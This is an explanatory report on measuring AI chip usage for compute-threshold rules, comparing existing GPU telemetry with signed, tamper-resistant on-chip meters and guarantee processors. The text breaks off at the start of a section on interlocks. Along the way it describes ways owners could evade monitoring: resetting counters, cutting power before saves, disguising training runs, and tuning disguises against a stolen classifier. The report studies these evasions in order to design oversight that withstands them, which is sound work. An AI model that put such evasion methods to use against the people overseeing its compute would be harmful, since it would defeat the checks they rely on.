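# Measuring AI chip usage: existing performance counters versus dedicated on-chip metering

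## Compute rules and what an AI chip reports about itself

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA leads the market. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of these chips at once, usually for two to four months. The amount of computation used to train a model roughly indicates what it can do, so some governments have written rules that apply above a set amount. To apply these rules, someone has to measure the computation used.

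There are two broad ways to measure AI chip usage. One relies on readings that the chips already produce for the engineers who tune programs and keep data centres running. The other adds a meter designed for oversight, which signs its readings cryptographically and cannot be reset by the chip's owner.

### Operations, rates and totals

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a theoretical peak close to 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

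Nobody needs to count the operations one by one to estimate that total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration of training in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. For language models, U is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish.

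The other method starts from the model's design. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through a model takes about two operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

C ≈ 6 × P × D

with P parameters and D training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, this gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

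Under the first formula, a cluster the size of Meta's running at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

### The thresholds

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider may still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

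These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

"Cumulative" compute covers more than the main training run. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines tell providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments that taught the developer's staff something but did not affect the model. Each operation counts as one, regardless of numerical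 precision.

The United States had a reporting rule for a little under fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary chose other criteria, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and ran on a cluster in one data centre, with fast networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That capacity equals roughly 100,000 H100s. Even at its full theoretical rate,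 such a cluster would need more than eleven days to perform 10^26 operations.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Federal policy has since moved away from compute as the test. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to take part in a voluntary review before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified benchmarking process decides which models the review covers, based on their capabilities in cyber operations.

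### Where the reported figures come from

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

The EU rules let a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as it documents its assumptions and, in its own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. The first figure the Commission receives may also be a forecast, because the duty to notify begins once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that in practice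 this point comes when the provider commits its chips to the run, a few days to two weeks before training starts.

In one worked example, the Commission estimates that a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. Changing only the utilisation to 30% would lower the estimate to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPU-hours came from the model's published documentation, but the utilisation was a guess that a reading from the chips might replace with a measurement.

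A dishonest provider can under-report the compute used in a run or omit the run altogether. To catch under-reporting, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator ask for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and the provider supplies every input, so careful fraud would go undetected. Erben and colleagues conclude that the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the figure directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

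CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that compute, unlike money or energy, has no generally accepted accounting standard. Large companies log their usage in systems they built themselves, and the records may not be comparable even between divisions of one company.

### Accounting, classification and limiting

"Measuring compute" can refer to any of three tasks, and a tool that does one of them well may be useless for another.

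Accounting establishes how much computation took place, giving a number that a regulator can compare with a threshold. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as signed measurements of the activity in a training run.

Classification establishes what a computation was for. A GPU multiplies matrices when it trains a model, runs a finished model for customers (inference), or simulates the weather, so a count of operations is not enough to identify the task. The number of chips working together, a steady high load over weeks, and the pattern of traffic between chips help to distinguish these uses. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but this was in cloud settings where nobody was trying to fool them.

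Limiting means that the chip stops or slows down after a set amount of work, which requires more than a count. The scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe also needs a licence, a signed message permitting the chip to do a certain amount of work, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when that amount runs out.

The difference affects how timely and accurate a reading has to be. An accounting figure can arrive a month late and be 20% off, and still serve the EU's purposes. A limit has to be enforced while the chip is running, and an error either halts a legitimate customer's work or lets a forbidden run continue. Accounting also tends to require classification. Even a perfect count of everything a company's chips did last year would not be the figure the AI Act requires, because someone would have to separate training from inference, and then remove the evaluations and failed experiments.

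Some proposals would also check the content of a workload, for instance whether the training data included material on weapons. That requires access to the data or the model, which a usage meter cannot provide.

### Readings that chips already give

Telemetry is any reading that a device gives about its own activity or state. AI chips provide three kinds that are relevant to compute.

**Management-interface statistics** come from the chip vendor's software for managing machines. NVIDIA's is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which gives readings such as the chip's utilisation, power draw, temperature and clock speed. Operators use it to find chips that are overheating, broken or idle. Utilisation here means the percentage of time the chip was busy, which is different from U in the formula above. For whole clusters, NVIDIA also offers the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM).

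**Performance counters** are registers inside the chip, each storing a number that goes up when a particular event occurs, such as an instruction or a memory access. The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over NVLink (the fast connection between GPUs) and traffic over PCIe (the connection to the host computer), according to an analysis by the research organisation RAND that Ansari cites. Programmers use them to find out why a program is slow, by setting the counters to zero, running part of the program and reading the result. The ability to reset a counter is convenient for programmers but a defect for oversight. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as the main difference between a performance counter and what they call a secure meter, whose value the user could not change or reset except under permitted conditions, such as the renewal of a licence.

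**Power readings** come from sensors on the chip's circuit board, and the management interface reports them. Power can also be measured outside the chip, at the server's power supply, at the rack or where electricity enters the building, and large facilities already meter it. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average draw of 150 kilowatts. A power reading does not directly measure the number of operations, and other heavy computing draws power too. But an outsider can measure power without trusting any software on the chip.

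### From sensor to verifier

A figure in a report to a regulator has passed through several hands. Take the power draw of one GPU:

1. A sensor on the board measures the voltage and the current flowing to the chip.
2. Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device itself, samples the sensor, averages the samples over a short period and converts them to watts.
3. The driver, through which the host computer's operating system controls the GPU, fetches the value from the firmware.
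4. A library, in this case NVML, hands the value to any program that requests it.
5. A monitoring program such as DCGM queries the library at regular intervals, attaches a time and an identifier for the chip, and stores the result.
6. The operator extracts the stored records, usually combines them across many chips, and sends a summary to the verifier, the outside party that wants a trustworthy figure.

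A performance counter reading takes much the same route, but it starts at a register instead of a sensor, and a program generally has to enable the counters it wants before it can read them.

The firmware comes from the vendor. The driver, the library and the monitoring program run on the host computer, where the owner has full administrative control, and the owner's staff carry out the last step. An ordinary reading contains nothing that would let the verifier detect a change made along the way. Protecting only the two ends would not be enough. O'Gara and colleagues stress that data also needs protection as it moves between components, for example from the performance counters to whatever part of the chip signs the readings.

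The sixth step is also harder in practice for very large clusters. With 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every half hour, so the set of chips in a run keeps changing and the logs become unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept aggregates, such as average utilisation and total running time, so they would not see readings from individual chips.

### Signatures, attestation and protected execution

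Proposals for making readings trustworthy draw on a small set of standard techniques from computer security.

*Signing* lets a recipient check where a message came from and that nobody has altered it. The device generates a pair of linked keys. It signs each message with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. In the arrangement O'Gara and colleagues describe, the verifier receives the public key before any measurement. If somebody changes even one digit of a signed reading, the check fails. But anyone who extracts the private key can sign whatever figures they like.

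An owner could resend last month's low reading, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number used only once, with each request. The chip must include the nonce in the message it signs, so the verifier can recognize an old message because it contains the wrong number.

*Secure boot* checks that a device's firmware has a valid signature from the manufacturer before the firmware runs. If the signature is missing or invalid, the device does not start. Personal computers commonly have this feature. It prevents an owner from simply installing modified firmware that halves every count.

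*Attestation* gives an outsider evidence about what a device is and what it is running. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware or other software, then signs the fingerprint and the verifier's nonce with a key unique to that device. The verifier compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Unlike secure boot, which acts inside the machine, attestation lets a remote verifier know which software was loaded.

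A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor whose contents other software on the machine cannot read or alter. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' programs without being able to see the customers' data. This service is known as confidential computing, and the H100 already has hardware for it. A TEE could also hold the code that reads a meter and signs the result.

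None of these techniques can correct a number that was wrong before it was signed. The verifier would still receive the wrong number, with a valid signature. Much of the disagreement over existing counters is about this problem, because signing their output is much easier than securing everything that happens before it.

### Owners, tenants and adversaries

Whether a reading can be trusted also depends on who might want to falsify it. A machine's owner has administrative rights over the host computer and can physically open the hardware, while a tenant only rents time on it. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud company is a tenant, so a regulator could compare the developer's report with the cloud company's own records, such as hardware configurations and chip-hours billed. This comparison is less useful if the developer and the cloud company have close ties or are the same firm.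 A determined tenant could also split a run across several clouds so that no single provider sees all of it.

Confidential computing was developed to protect an honest customer from others, including the cloud company. When metering is used for oversight, the chip's users are the potential attackers, and a user who owns the chip has it in its own building with nobody watching. O'Gara and colleagues note that the physical security of current TEEs was not designed for untrusted operators of that kind.

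How much protection is enough depends on how far such a party would go. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale with three levels from Aarne and colleagues, who published it in 2024:

- In a *minimally adversarial* context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A company that would shade an estimate but would never risk being found with altered hardware belongs here.
- In a *covertly adversarial* context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. One might think of a state that has signed an agreement and wishes to appear to keep it.
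- In an *openly adversarial* context, they will spend very large sums and do not mind discovery. A government that has seized chips, or has walked away from an agreement, would fit.

Even the lowest of these levels assumes some temptation to cheat, so a fully cooperative operator falls below the scale. For such a "friendly actor", O'Gara and colleagues think the existing management software may be the easiest solution, at least for showing how a cluster is configured.

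Ansari sorts adversaries by who they are, into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. This helps in judging their means, but less in judging their willingness to be caught, which seems more useful to people designing these measures. A very rich company may have the laboratory equipment to attack a chip and still be only minimally adversarial, because exposure would hurt it more than the extra compute would help. A seal that shows an inspector when someone has opened the device can deter such a company, but it achieves nothing against an openly hostile party, so in that case the meter itself has to withstand the attack.

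## The case for using the readings chips already give

An oversight scheme based on existing readings could start with the chips already in data centres. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation (2016) supports NVML's basic readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the work on the chip. The readings describe only the physical effects of a computation, such as heat, power draw and memory use, so a regulator could receive them without seeing a model's weights (its trained parameters) or its training data. Regulators could not use a new on-chip meter until chip firms had designed it and operators had bought chips that contain it.

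### What installed chips can report

Engineers can also now collect more detailed readings with much less slowdown. On GPUs older than Hopper, the H100's generation, they could measure arithmetic throughput and memory traffic only by profiling one small program at a time, which slowed it down. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) explains that Hopper added a feature that samples these figures through NVML for the whole chip while it works. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that reads 24 counters through a profiler and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

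Operators have their own reasons to measure chip usage. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of a fleet's arithmetic capacity is in use by combining the clock speed with one counter that shows how busy each chip's matrix-multiplication units are. The method doesn't require changes to the programs running on the fleet.

The idea of using these counters for oversight goes back at least to January 2024, when Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues published the RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They were looking for technical features that might justify exempting some AI chips from US export controls. According to Ansari, they suggested that designers could adapt the H100's existing counters by adding logic that gives each one a maximum value set by a licence. Their options for what to meter, which O'Gara and colleagues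 quote, include running time, total energy and the number of bytes sent to memory, as well as operations.

Only part of that proposal is ready to use, because today's chips have the counters but not the licence logic. Ansari still considers it the cheapest on-chip option, but also the weakest against a hostile owner, since the counters are accessible through firmware. Ansari would use the counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate.

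Those providers already hold much of the data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that cloud companies store technical records of their customers' usage for billing and managing their machines. They think a provider could probably tell from such records whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and check that against what the customer has declared. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers, and providers could monitor the others continuously.

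### Earlier workload classifiers

Until 2026, the evidence that telemetry can identify workloads was weaker than it appeared. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT research cluster. They took about 60 seconds of data from each GPU, covering seven readings such as utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. Their best classifier identified the type of neural network, out of 26, with 93% accuracy on data from the middle of a job. Accuracy fell to about 82% on the first minute, perhaps because loading and preparing data produces similar readings for every network.

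All the labelled jobs in this work were AI training, so the experiment could not test whether telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that it can. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for recognising AI training, but that figure probably has the same limitation. It comes from classifiers trained on datasets such as MIT's and covers ten model architectures, the same number as in the MIT collection.

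The MIT result also qualifies the claim about privacy. The readings contain no weights or training data, but they were enough to tell network designs apart, and a company might consider its design secret.

### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Rahman and Tajdari set out to answer a yes-or-no question: is this GPU training a model? They ran programs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip of the generation after the H100. Once a second they recorded nine NVML readings:

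- utilisation of the GPU and of its memory
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent and received over PCIe

The collection contains 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the experimenters disguised 421 of those as something else. Another 352 were inference, including chatbots, speech recognition and image generation. The remaining 185 were scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and other work, along with some idle GPUs.

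The classifier is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines the answers of many decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power draw varied by more than a certain amount, and learns from a different random sample of the labelled data. The classifier's input is 166 numbers calculated from a short window of readings. Some are averages and ranges, while others describe how a reading changes over time, such as whether power rises and falls in a regular cycle.

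The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. These results cover 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so they include both ordinary and disguised training.

A regulator would also want the method to work on chips released after the classifier is built. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, trained the classifier on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the B200. However, many of the programs ran on several GPU models, so this mostly tested familiar work on unfamiliar hardware. In a separate test with undisguised work, they left out one program at a time, and accuracy on the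 missing program averaged 97.6%. Variety in the training data mattered, since a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

They also checked NVML's power readings against a smart plug on a desktop computer, using 13,571 pairs of readings. When the workload wasn't disguised, each extra watt that NVML reported for the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. So the power sensor on that machine was reasonably accurate when nobody interfered with it.

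### False alarms

A monitoring system would check so many windows that a false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs that only served customers and did no training, the system would wrongly flag about 306 chips in each half-minute window. A single GPU produces 2,880 such windows a day, and about 88 of them would raise false alarms.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common training is. If 100 out of 10,000 windows contained training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. In the experiment, more than 97% of alarms were correct, largely because over half of the windows contained training.

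The classifier produces a probability, so a cloud company could reduce false alarms by acting only on high values, though it would miss more training. A regulator looking for very large runs could also ignore isolated alarms and wait until thousands of chips had looked like training for days. Waiting would work well if false alarms were scattered at random, but it would not help if a particular inference service resembled training and set off the alarm repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real customers' work, because it used programs that the researchers had chosen.

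### Disguised training

Most of the study tested the classifier against disguises. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results, ending up with 20 families of disguise. To simulate an evader using a new kind of disguise, they trained the classifier on every family but one and tested it on the one left out.

| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained only on undisguised work | Detected when new to a classifier trained on other disguises |
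|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Methods using several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Methods designed with knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained without disguised examples is easy to fool, and in one case it detected nothing. Training on some disguises helped it detect others, with average detection of a new family at 95.2%, or 92.2% if the last row of the table is included. After training on examples of a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

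In the last row, the evader could examine the inner workings of the previous round's classifier. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. The range of 43% to 87% is for a classifier already retrained on other attacks of this type. Before that retraining, the most successful attack had reduced detection to 6%. A regulator would be in that weaker position whenever someone obtained its current classifier, until it discovered the attack and collected examples.

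### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy readings to become more important as evaders learn to manipulate other readings. Inference needs only a forward pass through the model, while training adds a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training on a token therefore takes about three times the computation of inference and, they argue, three times the energy. An evader can change when that energy is used or do less training, but cannot train the model in the usual way without the backward pass.

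This argument holds if the number of tokens is fixed, but a verifier reading a power sensor does not know how many tokens the chip has processed. If energy use is proportional to computation, a GPU training on ten million tokens and an identical one running inference on thirty million could both draw 600 watts for an hour. Each would consume 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and that total does not show which one was training.

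Energy use is also not strictly proportional to computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used by operations on NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the location of the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. They then calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide behind a declared job if the verifier had a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a deliberately cautious upper limit, but an adversarial schedule they tested still hid at least 0.41 times the capacity.

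Measurements from commercial data centres show a difference between training and inference, though far less than three to one. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of cloud servers in which training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power, because many chips reached their peaks together, while inference stayed about 21% below it. An operator with enough customers could presumably keep its inference chips busier than that.

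Rahman and Tajdari's design relies less on the amount of power than their argument suggests. The version they propose for actual use has two stages. The first separates machine learning from everything else and uses all the data, including the absolute level of power draw. The second separates training from inference without the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which leaves mostly the pattern over time. A separate test on an H100 supports this choice. They calculated the operations per byte of data moved for 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 (35.3%) fell within the range typical of training.

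Other experiments also suggest that the pattern of power use over time helps identify training. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, and the update tends to draw less power because it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update was the most useful step for recognising training from the electric current flowing to an H200. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a classifier trained only on power readings from Llama training runs classified the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar. It rated inference and the training of an image-recognition network as less similar, while BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary. This experiment also used a single GPU.

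Disguising a training run does take extra energy and chip time, since the backward pass still has to run whatever else the evader does. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model. At the upper end, a developer would need more than three times as many chip-hours to finish the same run. Rahman and Tajdari consider such slowdowns unviable for the largest models. That seems plausible for a company in a commercial race, but less so for a government that wants a secret model and has chips to spare.

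### From eight GPUs to a regulated cluster

The classifier in the experiment detects training but does not measure how much. A regulator applying the EU's threshold needs the total computation used to train one model. If the classifier worked on every chip, it could help establish how many chips were training and for how long, but not how fast they were computing or which ones were training the same model.

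Each run used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, while Meta's Llama run used 16,384. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Their results with several GPUs support this, although the nine readings do not include NVLink traffic. They did not test communication between machines, which uses different equipment.

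The range of software was limited too. The disguises used PyTorch, a common programming framework, and an evader who wrote lower-level code would have more control over the chip's behaviour. The ordinary work did not include inference services with many simultaneous users, which are a large part of what commercial data centres run. All the chips came from NVIDIA, but Google and Amazon also train models on chips they design themselves.

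The experiment's most important assumption was that nobody had tampered with the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a tenant, because the company controls the software that collects the readings. In that setting, a good classifier in each cloud would also help find training that a tenant has split across several providers. But when the chip's owner is the suspect, the results hold only if hardware protections prevent the owner from altering or replacing the readings, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge.

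### A public observatory

Telemetry from large, real training runs, labelled with what each job was doing, would fill some of these gaps. Frontier AI companies would probably not publish the labels, and independent researchers do not have enough chips for runs of that size. Publicly funded projects that train open models have large enough runs and can publish the labels. Under a proposal for an "Open Compute Verification Observatory", public computing centres would therefore publish their labelled telemetry.

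Switzerland is the suggested starting point. Its Alps cluster has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and a Swiss public project has used it to develop Apertus, an open model with published training data. Centres in other countries could join later, and researchers could add measurements from outside the chips once there is a system for collecting and comparing the data. The eventual aim is an international body that sets common standards for measuring AI workloads.

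Satellite navigation inspired the proposal. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, official channels gave the public little information. Within roughly two months, volunteers had built Galmon, a network of receivers that monitors the satellites independently. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signal to everyone and the EU publishes the signal's format.

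The proposal's author acknowledges that the comparison with the Galileo volunteers is imperfect. GPU telemetry stays inside the data centre, and an operator may not even record it, so an observatory would depend on operators choosing to publish. The Galileo volunteers also didn't have to deal with anyone trying to deceive them. Voluntary participation would attract mainly the organisations that worry regulators least. It might even do harm if companies offered it as a substitute for real verification and governments accepted it. The author replies that the observatory would give researchers a shared record of how real clusters behave and some practice in international cooperation while stronger methods are being developed, and that it would not be meant to police anyone.

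On those terms the proposal looks worthwhile, especially for studying false alarms. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Data from public computing centres, which run many kinds of scientific software, could provide an answer. These centres have no reason to disguise their training, however, so researchers would have to stage examples of disguised training. Publishing the archive would also let anyone build a close copy of a regulator's classifier and test disguises against it in private, a risk the author does not raise. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed worst against evaders with that kind of knowledge, so a regulator would be wise to keep some of its classifier's training data secret.

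## The case for meters built for oversight

Users can reset performance counters, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, so the owner of an AI chip can hide work without opening the machine. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of an H100's peak, for 30 days, for a total of about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP. If the owner resets the counter to zero after 29 days, an inspector who reads it at the end of day 30 will see about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, one thirtieth of the total. Signing that reading would not help, because the counter does hold that number.

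A meter designed for oversight could use the same counting circuits as existing performance counters. But the chip's owner must not be able to write to the register, and the total must be kept when the chip loses power.

### What to count and when to reset

O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter to be able to count:

- arithmetic operations
- instructions of all kinds
- use of the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices
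- data moved to and from memory
- data sent off the chip

Only the count of arithmetic operations corresponds to a legal threshold. The other figures would help with classification, and off-chip traffic would probably help most. A regulator could also use the traffic count to check that a cluster stays within an agreed bandwidth.

A meter tied to a licence can reset to zero at each renewal, but one used only for accounting may not need resets. If it keeps a lifetime total, the verifier can subtract one reading from the next. For example, readings of 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP on 1 March and 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP on 1 April mean the chip performed 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in March. A missed inspection does little harm because the next reading still includes the work, although it doesn't show when the chip did it.

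A monotonic counter can keep such a total, because its value can only rise and is retained without power. The value must also be signed. O'Gara and colleagues think a small cryptographic module might be enough for this, instead of a full trusted execution environment. Such a module stores a key and performs a few fixed tasks, so its designers have a better chance of proving mathematically that certain attacks on it are impossible.

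### Surviving a power cut

An ordinary register loses its contents when the power goes off, so the owner could reset a meter that relied on one by cutting the power. To prevent this, the chip has to copy the count to memory that holds data without power. O'Gara and colleagues consider flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, a likely candidate.

Flash is slow to write, and frequent writing wears it out. Saving the count once a second would take 31.5 million writes a year, while saving it once an hour would take 8,760. The hourly schedule spares the flash but leaves up to an hour of work unsaved:

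4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 s = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about one part in seven million of a 10^25 threshold, so an accidental loss would hardly matter. However, an owner who knew the schedule could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes and restart the chip, and the saved total would never rise. The restarts would slow down a training run, but developers already save their progress at intervals so that they can resume after a failure.

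O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining hourly saves with a capacitor, a component that stores a small electric charge. When the supply fails, the charge powers the meter long enough to copy the latest count to flash. The owner gains nothing from cutting the power unless they can disable the capacitor.

In another of their options, which needs no capacitor, the chip rounds its count up by a set amount every time it starts. They don't think a design without a capacitor would suit an exact count of arithmetic, but if an approximate count is enough, rounding up could account for work done since the last hourly save. To avoid undercounting, the chip would have to add the most it could have done in that time, which for an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

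Rounding up would inflate honest operators' counts by an amount that depends on how often their chips lose power. *Part II* of a series on hardware for verifying AI rules (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions that Meta's Llama 3 training had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had cut the power to a single machine with eight GPUs, rounding up would have added at most 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.04% of the run. If each had cut the power to all 16,384 GPUs, it would have added up to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than two thirds of the run's actual compute. A rule based on rounding up would therefore need operators to restart software without switching off the hardware, which they can often do.

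A more drastic way to make a count irreversible is for the chip to burn a tiny fuse at each step, which the owner cannot easily restore. O'Gara and colleagues think this is practical only for numbers that stay small and rarely change, such as how many licences a chip has activated. It might also work for a very coarse compute count. With one fuse for every 10^20 FLOP, the chip in the example would burn a fuse about every three days and use fewer than 400 in three years.

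The register also has to be large enough not to overflow. A 64-bit counter can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10^19, so at 10^15 operations per second it would fill up in about five hours and return to zero, which has the same effect as a reset. Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes, or 96 bits, for each chip's FLOP count. At the same rate, a 96-bit counter would take about 2.5 million years to fill. A designer could also keep the 64-bit register and count in units of a trillion operations, because regulators don't need the last twelve digits.

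### The guarantee processor

In a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne propose a more general device than a secure meter, which produces a few numbers. Their "guarantee processor" is a small, separate processor that observes an AI chip, checks its work against agreed rules and signs the result. Together with an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering, it forms a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could revise them without replacing the hardware.

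Depending on where it sits, the guarantee processor could draw on several kinds of information:

- The chip's main memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results, so direct access could support claims about the model's design.
- The instructions sent to the chip show which calculations it has to perform.
- Network traffic shows which chips are working together.
- Performance counters give operation counts and memory activity.
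- Power use gives a separate measurement to compare with the others.

Some of these sources are more trustworthy than others. In *Interim Report*, an earlier account of the design, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) warn that a verifier may not be able to fully trust what a GPU reports about itself if the GPU's design is secret or too complicated to check. In that case, the guarantee processor could still rely on its own clock cycles and any data passing through it on the way in or out, but memory contents and usage figures may depend on the GPU reporting them accurately.

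The main argument for a separate processor is that it would be easier to audit. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors, and its maker keeps the design secret. The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler. Speed also matters less, so its designers have less reason to add the complicated shortcuts that tend to contain security flaws. They could also publish the whole design without revealing anything about the GPU.

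Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Designers could also use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so that an attacker at the factory would not know which part of the chip to sabotage. Or they could buy three processors from different manufacturers, run the same checks on all of them and accept the result that at least two produce. This protects against one bad supplier, although one compromised processor might still disrupt the chip's work.

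It is harder to decide how much data the processor should be able to access. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear whether performance counters would be enough to classify a workload, or whether the processor would need to inspect the program's memory. Wider access would allow better checks, but it would also put more confidential data at risk and give attackers more targets. A plain FLOP meter avoids most of this problem because it only counts floating-point operations.

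### The interlock

A guarantee processor that only listens from the side may receive false data. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design therefore puts part of the system on the path that data and instructions take to the AI chip. They call this part an interlock. It works roughly as follows:

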